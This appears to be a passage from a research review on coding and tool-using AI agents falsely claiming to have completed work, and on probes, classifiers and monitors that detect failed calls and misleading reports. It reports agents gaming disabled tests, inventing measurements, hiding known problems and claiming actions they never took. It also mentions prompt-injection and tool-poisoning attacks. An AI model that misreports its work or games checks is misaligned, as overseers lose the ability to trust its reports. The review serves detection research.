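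Some instructions left agents little room to report a problem because they required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed these format requirements for three models, the rate of unreported obstacles fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems lowered the rate from 63.8% to 25.0% in one model, from 77.5% to 30.0% in another and from 83.3% to 50.0% in the third. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

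### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

All these rates come from benchmarks, whereas *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions with both a final report and a log of actions, the report mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so most actions had to go unmentioned, and the figure doesn't measure dishonesty. But the omissions limit what a developer can check. A language model that saw only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log scored an average F1 of 0.20.

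The study also compared each report with the agent's earlier plan, which bears directly on whether agents confuse planned and completed actions. The researchers sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and computed

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / |plan|

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / |report|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both the plan and the log in the same order, and |plan| is the number of steps in the plan. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run tests. It then reads twice and writes, but reports that it wrote and ran tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A positive repair score means the report matches the plan better than it matches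 the actions.

The median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. The score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. This could mean that agents partly write their reports from what they intended to do. But some of the correlation may come from how the measures are defined. A log that contains only reading steps will match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both the repair score and the measured departure from the plan. Controlling for the lengths of the three lists barely changed the result, but it doesn't remove this problem.

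Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't give a reliable rate of false claims, but they do give examples. In one session, an agent reported that "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run them. The researchers asked a language model whether the log supported each claim of this kind. Of 99 difficult claims, the model judged 67% supported, while the human check found support for 36%.

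User complaints also provide evidence of misreporting, but they cannot show how often it happens either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 6,623 descriptions of failures in Reddit posts, of which 679 (10.3%) concerned agents that had misreported their actions. People post about failures that they notice and find annoying. A follow-up survey of 73 users found almost no relationship between how often Reddit posts mentioned each kind of failure and how many participants had experienced it.

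### Why judge models miss false claims

Language models were lenient judges in the coding study, and they also had trouble recognising false successes in customer service. Advani asked five models to decide whether customer service agents had completed their tasks, and measured how well their scores separated false successes from real ones. One prompt included a checklist, another asked for a step-by-step review, and another left out the agent's closing message. The best AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

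Simple text classifiers did much better. One based on weighted counts of words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. If reviewers checked the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the runs they checked would be false alarms.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident language as evidence of success. The judges gave higher completion scores to failed runs with phrases like "successfully" than to failed runs in which the agent admitted failure. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn that some confident wording, or some sequences of tool responses, tend to go with failure. But the examples need to come from the setting where the classifier will be used. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, scored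 at most about 0.70.

The mix of domains may also have raised the classifier's score. Telecoms runs make up 44% of the real successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a classifier that only recognised telecoms conversations would reach an AUROC of about 0.71 on the full data. This cannot explain the whole gap, since the classifier also scored 0.83 on the judges' sample, which Advani had balanced across domains.

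On AppWorld, a classifier scored an AUROC of 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but the comparison is less fair than it looks because they had different tasks. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task. The data contained only failed runs, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score 0.5. The classifier used the sequence of actions, not words, to predict which failed runs the agent would label as successes. Sequences in which the agent looked up a lot of information but changed little were a strong clue.

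OverclaimBench gave its judge a list of the files that the agent had not touched, so the judge only had to compare the list with the report. Advani's judges had a harder task because they had to infer from the conversation whether the database had changed. Probes on activations face the same difficulty, and the text classifiers are a strong baseline for the probes.

### What developers measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

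A model can evidently do well on one test of honest reporting and badly on another. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's card, puts Fable 5's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 gave misleading reports in 40 of 100 reviews.

The same card covers Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's analysis of 886 sessions of internal use. Recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic nevertheless rated Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low. That rating combines deception with other problems, such as helping users with harmful requests, so it does not measure how often Mythos 5 falsely claims to have completed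 work.

According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent, Codex, sometimes falsely claimed to have completed very difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. Good test results for a newer model would not rule out such false claims, because "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

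### Four explanations for the same false report

Suppose an agent's attempt to update settings.py returns an error, and 50 steps later the agent reports that it updated every file. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

| Explanation | What happened | What the hidden states would show |
|---|---|---|
| Never registered | The model processed the error message without representing that the update had failed | No sign of the failure at any point |
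| Registered, then lost | The model represented the failure at first, but no longer did when it wrote the report | A sign of the failure after the error, but not during the report |
| Registered, but not used | The model still represented the failure, but this did not affect what it wrote | A sign of the failure during the report, with no effect on the wording |
| Knowingly misreported | The model represented the failure and chose to hide it | A sign of the failure during the report, which influences how the model hides it |

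The decision models that followed false records fit the third explanation best, because probes could detect failures that the models' choices did not reflect. But those models choose from a list of options, and an agent that writes its own report may work differently.

In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This is some evidence against the possibility that they counted the files and made small mistakes, because false claims should then have become rarer as the unread share grew. The agents may never have compared what they had read with what was requested, and so never registered the gap, or they may have made the comparison and ignored the result. Delegation makes the first explanation more plausible, since an agent may have only its subagents' reports to go on. Smyth and colleagues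 quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

In Guo and colleagues' tasks, the logs contain lines such as "Dose found: None", followed by a confident answer about the dose. These runs are short, so the models probably did not lose the information. The effect of instructions also suggests that the models often had it, because telling an agent to report problems cannot help it report a failure that left no trace. The instruction could, however, make the agent reread its transcript more carefully.

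Experiments on why models game tasks provide more direct evidence for the fourth explanation. In one experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart-drawing program run in under 150 milliseconds without changing the program's output, and to mark the work as ready only if it succeeded. The automatic test that would have checked this was switched off. In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by changing the output, noted in its reasoning that nothing would catch this, and marked the work as ready.

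The researchers restarted one of these runs from just before that decision. When they added a notice that the test was back on, the model stopped marking the faulty work as ready, but a notice that the test was still off had little effect. The model must therefore have represented the problem, and its decision depended on whether anyone would find it.

The same model behaved differently in another run. The speed measurements were erratic and never fell below 150 milliseconds, but the model reasoned its way to an estimate of about 149 and marked the work as ready. It still did so in 55 of 57 restarted runs with the test back on, and in 73 of 96 without the notice. None of the four explanations fits this well. The model had registered the unfavourable measurements but reached a more convenient conclusion, and the prospect of a check did not seem to deter it.

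A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it knew about a problem that it did not report. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often bypassed a code check that it was supposed to pass. When the researchers then asked whether the task was fully complete and correct, the model acknowledged a problem in its reasoning in 92% of cases, but in its reply in only 33%. In most of these cases, the model had noticed the problem and kept track of it. In other cases, the reasoning doesn't show what the model knew. When an automated reviewer asked DeepSeek v4 Pro whether it had verified the speed, the model invented measurements in 109 of 691 replies, usually without any sign in its reasoning of a plan to deceive. It may have hidden what it knew without writing this down, or produced a typical reassuring reply without using what it knew.

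Anthropic reports a related weakness in Mythos 5.1. When told to assert something it knows to be false, the model complies more often than recent Claude models do. Most agents in these studies, however, received no such instruction.

Training could produce any of the four. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward reports that sound complete, or that a model may learn to aim only at claiming completion because, on the easy tasks it trains on, the claim is always true. OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training models to admit when a task was impossible. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews. These accounts describe how false reporting could arise, but not what a model represents when it writes a particular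 false report.

A probe could help explain a false report by testing whether the model still represents the failure when the agent writes "I updated every file". If the probe detected the failure just after the error but not at this point, the model has probably lost the information or stored it in a form the probe cannot read. If the probe still detects the failure, the model might be ignoring the information or hiding it. Telling these apart would require an experiment that varies a condition, such as whether the agent expects anyone to check its work.

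## Probes that predict failed tool calls and failed tasks

To explain a false report about settings.py, a probe would have to detect that one particular action had not taken effect. Most probes that researchers have built for agents predict something else, such as whether a tool call is wrong or whether the whole task will fail.

### Reading the last token of a call

An agent's refund call usually ends with a closing bracket. Through attention, the hidden state at that last token can combine the information needed to judge the call, including the customer's request, the tool's description and every argument. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained linear probes on this hidden state in open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 750 requests, and an automatic checker classified the text of each call without running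 it. The table gives invented refund examples of each error and shows how often Qwen3-8B, one of the models, made it.

| Error | Example | Share of Qwen3-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Refunds order B instead of order A | 5.5% |
| Wrong type | Gives the amount as text instead of a number | 4.1% |
| Unnecessary call | Issues a refund when the customer only asked about the policy | 0.9% |
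| Invented tool or argument | Uses a tool that the shop does not have | 0.4% |
| Missing argument | Leaves out the order number | 0.1% |
| Syntax error | Leaves out a bracket | 0.1% |

A simple program can catch a missing bracket or a wrong type before the call runs, but a call that refunds the wrong order would pass those checks. A probe would be most useful for errors like that.

The researchers compared their probes with the model's own confidence, measured by perplexity:

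perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the call, and p_t is the probability the model gave token t. Perplexity is higher when the model is less confident. It would be about 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5.

| | Models with about 8 billion parameters | Models with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probes | Mostly above 0.80 | About 0.06 higher |
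| AUROC of perplexity | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Correct calls wrongly flagged when the probe catches 90% of errors | 50–60% | About 34% |

The probes worked best in the middle to late layers. Even in the large models, the probes would raise many false alarms. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 calls wrong, a probe that catches 90 of those errors would also flag about 306 of the 900 correct calls.

Some of the probes' success may come from recognising the programming language. Qwen3-8B made errors in about 4% of Python requests, 38% of JavaScript requests and 40% of Java requests. Ranking its calls by language alone would give an AUROC of about 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.79 for watt-tool-70B, so language does not explain why probes worked better on larger models.

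A second dataset, with 35,781 requests that all used Python, avoids this problem. Probes on five models with 8 billion parameters scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on it, so they must detect something besides the language. But when Yeats and colleagues trained probes for wrong values on one dataset and tested them on the other, the best scores were only 0.70 to 0.75.

Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on three kinds of error and tested them on the other three. Many of these probes still scored above 0.75, and those on large models scored higher. They take this as evidence of a general representation of incorrect calls. But if several kinds of error are more common in Java and JavaScript, probes could also do better on this test by detecting the programming language.

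High overall accuracy can hide missed errors. In an earlier study, *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that combined final-layer hidden states from the tool's name, the arguments and the closing bracket. It was 86% accurate on GPT-OSS-20B but caught only 53% of the wrong calls. On Qwen-7B it was 74% accurate, while labelling every call correct would have been 83% accurate. Asking the model for the same call three times and checking whether the answers agreed was about 94% accurate on both models, but required running the model more often.

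### Probes under attack

An attacker can make an agent issue a wrong call by hiding instructions in an email or web page the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes only on ordinary runs and tested them under prompt injection and two other kinds of attack, system override and tool poisoning. The tasks involved office work, banking, travel and messaging.

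They compared the probes with the average entropy of the call's tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Each cell gives the probe's AUROC, then entropy's.

| Model | Ordinary use | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.711 / 0.733 |
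| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.642 / 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 / 0.736 | 0.702 / 0.763 | 0.431 / 0.758 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

Under system override, the probe's score on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.695 to 0.431, so it tended to rate correct calls as more suspicious than wrong ones. Entropy's score hardly changed. Entropy scored higher than the probe in all 12 cells, but only the gap for Qwen2.5-14B under system override was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other attacks did not lower the probe's score on Qwen2.5-14B.

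The comparison with entropy is not quite fair, because Bhandari and Lingthep's probe used the hidden state just before the model started the call, whereas entropy was computed from the finished call. The probe also used only the final layer and had only 1,027 training records across all three models. These differences may explain why Yeats and colleagues instead found that probes outperformed perplexity. A probe on the last token of the call might be more robust to the same attacks, but neither study tested this.

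### Checking the workspace instead

Some wrong calls conflict with facts that ordinary software can look up, such as whether a file exists. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, built a checker for coding agents that uses these facts and needs no access to the model's activations. Before a command runs, the checker does the following:

1. It works out what the command takes for granted. For example, "python reproduce.py" requires a file called reproduce.py in the current folder.
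2. It checks each requirement in the agent's workspace without changing anything.
3. If a requirement is false, it warns the agent and names the problem.

If φ(a) is the set of requirements of action a, and s is the current state of the workspace, the checker looks for

H(a, s) = all requirements in φ(a) that are false in s

and gives a warning if this set is not empty. When it cannot tell whether a requirement holds, it lets the command through.

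On 2,508 actions that people had labelled, 94% of the checker's warnings were correct, and it caught 72% of the invalid actions. Its F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for the best of three language model judges. The checker took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action. When it ran alongside a live agent on 79 tasks, it reduced running time by 15.8% without lowering the number of tasks solved.

The 94% figure would probably be lower in ordinary use. More than half of the test actions were invalid, compared with about 8% of the calls in an earlier sample of agent runs, and false alarms make up a larger share of warnings when errors are rarer. Most of the missed errors involved requirements that the checker did not extract from the command.

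The checker and the probes also catch different errors. The checker can detect a missing file, which the model may have no information about. But if the agent edits the wrong file and that file exists, the call meets every requirement and the checker reports no error. A probe might detect this error if the user's request named the right file. No study has compared the two methods on the same calls.

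### From single calls to whole tasks

An agent can make several wrong calls and still finish its task, so other researchers have trained probes on the final result. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, studied three coding models that had up to ten turns to solve each task. Their action representation probe works in four steps:

1. At each turn, take the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the action, just before the action runs.
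2. Average these hidden states over the run. The average leaves out the final "submit" command, so that the probe cannot simply detect that the agent submitted an answer.
3. Rescale the average and reduce it from thousands of numbers to 64, using principal component analysis. This method keeps the directions along which the averages vary most.
4. Fit a logistic classifier that predicts success from the 64 numbers.

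The researchers also tested a second internal method, which measures how far the hidden states move during the run. For comparison, they used two methods that need only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. One averages them, and the other, holistic trajectory calibration (HTC), uses 48 features of how they change over the run. The table gives each method's AUROC.

| Model | Tasks | Solved | Average token probability | HTC | Movement of hidden states | Action representation probe |
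|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
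| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action representation probe was best in eight of the nine rows. The exception, DeepSeek on Bash, comes from the smallest set, which has 200 tasks.

These comparisons lack a text baseline. From the second action onwards, the hidden states can contain information about the results of earlier commands, including error messages. HTC and the average token probability use only the model's confidence, so they don't use those messages directly. A classifier that counted words in the transcript might predict failure as well as the probe does.

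The average also needs the whole run, so the probe as tested can't be used to predict failure early. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure during the run, in a crafting game called TextCraft and in the simulated shop WebShop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe estimated the chance of failure, and the system stopped the run if the estimate exceeded a threshold. After one round, the probe on Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft had an AUROC of 0.86.

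Repeated checks can stop more runs that would have succeeded, because a run has to pass all of them. If two checks each let through 98% of successful runs, the share that passes both could be as low as 96%. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds together, so that about 90% of successful runs would reach the end. In the best case, this saved 60.2% of the tokens the agent would otherwise have generated.

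### The difficulty of the task

A probe can achieve such results by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything about how a particular run is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from the Django project. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once.

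Suppose a predictor has no access to the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the ten attempts at the easy task and 0.9 for the ten at the hard task. There are ten failed and ten successful runs in total, so AUROC is computed over 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run.

| Failed run | Successful run | Number of pairs | Higher failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
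| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | The failed run |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | The successful run |

Ties count as half, so the overall AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The predictor therefore scores well overall but can't identify which attempt at a given task will fail.

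In general, the overall score is a weighted average:

A_overall = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_between

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the Django example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.50 and A_between is 81/82, or 0.99. With more tasks, w becomes tiny. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, it was about 0.0007, so the overall score depended almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that w is exactly zero when each task has only one run. An overall AUROC then can't show that a probe detects anything specific to the run.

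Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks that weren't in its training data, so memorising particular tasks couldn't improve its results. But a probe could still learn what hard tasks have in common and detect them from the first round.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Bulut tested how well a probe separates successful from failed attempts at the same problem, using 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at each of 128 mathematics problems. A probe on the first four tokens scored 0.849 overall. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, it scored 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. Bulut then trained a new probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state. This probe scored 0.556 after 32 tokens, so the hidden states contained a little information about the individual attempt.

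The best evidence for agents comes from coding runs that Silva and colleagues recorded to probe for program properties. Two models each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from these runs after one, three, five and ten turns, and compared only attempts at the same task. The probes' average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2.

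These low scores don't seem to come from a faulty method. The same hidden states almost perfectly predicted which software project the agent was working on, and a feature containing the outcome, which the researchers added as a check, scored 1.0. For Laguna-XS.2, the data rule out a score of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal.

Few of the other probes have faced this test:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Repeated runs of the same task? | AUROC within a task |
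|---|---|---|---|
| Yeats and colleagues | Wrong call | No | – |
| Healy and colleagues | Wrong call | No | – |
| Bhandari and Lingthep | Wrong call | No, one run per task and condition | – |
| Mammen and colleagues | Task success | No | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | Task failure | Yes, 4 or 8 | Not reported |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Task failure | Yes, 10 | 0.509 and 0.513 |

Ruan and colleagues could calculate the missing figure from data they already have. For tool calls, the equivalent test would be to sample many calls for the same request and check whether the probe separates wrong calls from right ones. This objection applies less to the middle-layer veto that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested, because their offline data contained successful and failed versions of every step, with the same goal.

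### When stopping early is worthwhile

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found similar results for monitors that read the agent's transcript instead of its hidden states. The early monitors they tested had a within-task AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55. Prediction improved later in the run. In one large collection of coding runs, the AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

Failures were also easier to predict in weaker agents. Among 17 models, the score within a task was 0.832 for the weakest but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Mammen et al. and Ruan et al. probed models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for stronger agents.

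To find out how accurate a monitor must be to help, the researchers replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted the tasks the agent solved. They simulated monitors of varying accuracy that could stop a run after five turns, and compared them with a policy that had no monitor but favoured tasks with a high expected chance of success relative to their token use. On the Laguna-XS.2 runs, adding a monitor helped only when its AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million.

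The threshold is high because a false alarm discards a run that would have solved its task, and the policy already uses few tokens on hopeless tasks. The threshold also depends heavily on the setting. In another collection, even a perfect monitor did not help at token budgets of 2 to 10 million.

This result is compatible with the large savings Ruan and colleagues report. They compared their system with a baseline that let every run finish, and stopping runs on hard tasks saves tokens even if the probe can't distinguish between attempts at the same task. That may be enough for a company that wants to reduce its computing costs.

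### A wrong call, a failed task and a missing effect

Neither kind of probe has the right target for detecting that an action did not take effect. In the refund example, the three kinds of failure can occur separately:

| What happens | Is the call wrong? | Does the customer get the right refund? | Does the task fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call is correct, but the payment system fails silently and the agent does not check | No | No | Yes |
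| The agent leaves out the order number, receives an error and sends a corrected call | The first one is | Yes, after the second call | No |
| The agent refunds the order but forgets to change the delivery address | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent keeps planning the refund but never sends the call | There is no call | No | Yes |

The last row resembles a real failure described in *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system that searches for ways agents go wrong. An agent kept planning a required call but never made it, and the run ended with nothing created. A probe on the last token of the call could not have flagged this failure because there was no such token.

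In the first row, the call ends before the payment system replies, so a probe on the call's last token can't detect the failure. Shan and colleagues' checker has the same limit because it inspects the workspace only before the action. Both methods can predict that an action is likely to fail but can't confirm that it worked.

A task probe can use later evidence, but its label covers the whole run. That label would mark the third row as a failure even though the customer received the refund, and the second row as a success even though the first call achieved nothing. Averaging the hidden states of all actions makes it even harder to identify which action failed.

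The difference matters when an agent moves on after an error. In an earlier sample of coding runs, Shan and colleagues traced 1,606 cases in which a command had failed because it referred to something that did not exist. In 30.3% of them, the agent never successfully retried the command, and it typically continued for another 18 steps. If a probe predicts a high chance of failure during those steps, it might be detecting only that the task is hard. To show that it detects that the command did not take effect, researchers would have to read the hidden states after the tool's reply, in repeated runs where the same call sometimes works and sometimes fails.

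## Probes that flag a false claim of completion

An agent writes its final report after its tools have returned results, so a probe on the report can use evidence that did not exist when the agent called the tools. *AgentDecept*, a benchmark built on AppWorld's simulated apps, provides the closest test of such a probe.

### How AgentDecept labelled its runs

The benchmark adds some form of pressure to 257 AppWorld tasks, producing 477 variants. The agent may see a notice telling it to leave out certain records, find that a file is empty, or hit a quota that blocks further searches. In one Gmail task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

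A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled each run in two stages:

1. It listed the agent's claims, the tool results and the facts the agent had learned, with an exact quotation and a turn number for each.
2. In a separate call, it used only this list to decide whether the agent had misled the user.

The researchers repeated this three times per run and accepted a verdict if at least two agreed. Honest reports of failure did not count as misleading. The judge sorted misleading reports into falsification (an explicit claim contradicted by the tool results), concealment (leaving out an important fact the agent knew) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem).

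The agents write each message together with the code to run, so they receive the result only on the next turn. The judge therefore needed evidence that an agent already had information about a problem before labeling its report as concealment or equivocation, but not before labeling it as falsification. If an agent writes "I have deleted the threads" above a deletion command that then fails, and never corrects the claim, the claim counts as false. As with a refund call, a probe on those words could not have detected the failure.

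### What the probes caught

The researchers replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that had not produced them. For each kind of misleading report, they trained a linear probe on the model's layer 27 hidden states for the text the agents had written. A run's score was the highest probe score on any token. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so they added dialogues that Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote from 12 templates. The table gives the results on 332 real runs by Gemini models, with the number of runs caught calculated from the percentages.

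| Target | Misleading runs | Other runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% (7) | 56.8% (21) | 100% (37) |
| Any of the three kinds | 39 | 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% (7) | 35.9% (14) | 74.4% (29) |

The falsification probe missed four in five false reports at the strictest setting, despite its near-perfect AUROC of 0.979. The samples are also small. At the 2% setting, the probe caught 21 of 37 runs, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

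The combined detector raises an alarm if any of the three probes does. At the 2% false-alarm setting, it caught seven fewer misleading runs, even though there were two more to catch. Each probe adds its own false alarms, so keeping the total at 2% probably required stricter thresholds for all three.

The hit and false alarm rates also aren't directly comparable, because the researchers counted hits per run but false alarms per turn. Runs on the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a probe with a 2% false alarm rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest 16-turn runs (1 − 0.98^16).

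The AUROC suggests that the real figure is much lower. At the 2% setting, the probe missed 43.2% of the false reports, and any honest run it flagged must have scored higher than all of those. But the AUROC is 0.979, which means that an honest run outscores a false report in only about 2.1% of pairs. The share of honest runs flagged is therefore at most 0.021/0.432, or about 4.9%, provided that the AUROC and the hit rates use the same run scores. In that case, most of the false alarms must come from a few runs with several each.

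### One model reading another model's report

Gemini wrote the reports, but the hidden states come from GLM-4.7-Flash, which read only the text. The result shows that GLM's representations of the transcripts separate the reports the judge called false from the rest. It does not show whether Gemini represented the failure when it claimed success, because the same text would produce the same GLM states whatever had happened inside Gemini.

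This representation would be most useful if it encoded a contradiction between the claim and an earlier tool result. Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone is enough to show that it is false. But the probe could also be responding to quota warnings and error messages, to an overconfident style, or to the kind of task in which agents tend to fail. The probe results include no text baseline to help rule these out. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that a trained text classifier predicted false reports better than activations did when agents were under no pressure to hide their reasoning.

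The judge that assigned the labels also worked from text, so a high AUROC means that the probe's scores match those labels, including any that are wrong.

When the text doesn't show whether a claim is true, only the speaker's own hidden states can help. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests with hidden goals, a probe on the speakers' activations separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the transcripts had the same structure. A third model reading the same denials would have had almost no evidence for telling them apart. Some completion claims are just as hard to check from the text. For example, no tool result can contradict an agent that says it double-checked a total in its head.

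However, replaying transcripts works for closed models such as Gemini, whose hidden states outsiders cannot read, and it lets one probe cover many agents.

### A design for a completion-claim probe

What follows is a design that combines methods from several studies. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

The labels should come from the environment. When the agent writes "I refunded order A", software checks the database and records whether the refund exists and whether any evidence of failure had reached the agent by then. Failures that left no such evidence make a good control, because no probe should be able to detect them. If a probe scores well above 0.5 on them, it must be using something else, such as which tasks tend to have unreliable tools.

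Next, the researcher pairs true claims with false ones, changing only which order the database reply lists as refunded. Inserting the final sentence by hand guarantees identical wording, but then the agent has not chosen to make the claim. The data should therefore also include claims that agents wrote themselves, in repeated runs where the same call sometimes fails.

The training data also needs reports of failure, both true and false:

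| Report | Refund in the database | No refund in the database |
|---|---|---|
| "I refunded order A" | True | False |
| "I could not refund order A" | False | True |

With only the upper row, "the claim is false" and "the refund is missing" would always have the same label, so nobody could tell which one the probe had learned. In Jayabahu's example of this ambiguity, two probes classified every held-out honest case correctly, but on the same set of deceptive cases their AUROCs for predicting the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

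False claims may be rare in the agent's own runs, so the researcher may have only a handful to train a probe on. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem with spam and dishonest answers. When they had one to ten positive examples, training on hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05. For spam, doubling the number of positives with synthetic examples helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Using synthetic examples to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the model that wrote the examples. Probes trained on the synthetic dialogues in *AgentDecept* could also learn the style of the model that wrote them.

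A probe that reads the last token of the claim can use information from the whole claim and every earlier tool reply. Averaging activations over the whole report is less reliable, because the average can mostly reflect the response's length, as *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found. Taking the highest score of any token gives long reports more chances to cross the threshold.

To avoid differences in wording, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a fixed question to the transcript, fill in the answer once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. The subtraction removes anything the context adds to both scores. For the refund, the question could be "Did the refund for order A go through?" However, a question can make a model work out a state it had not already worked out, as happened with the boxes. The score would then show what the agent could have reported rather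 than what it represented while writing its report. A researcher who wants to explain false reports should therefore also probe the claim itself. In either case, the researcher should choose the layer using validation tasks, never the test tasks.

All runs and variants of a task belong in the same split. The 477 variants in *AgentDecept* come from 257 tasks, so a random split would put versions of one task in both the training and test sets. Some tools should also appear only in the test set. If a probe trained on refunds and file edits fails on calendar bookings, it has probably learned the format of particular replies. Scores should compare runs of the same task, so that detecting hard tasks doesn't raise the probe's score.

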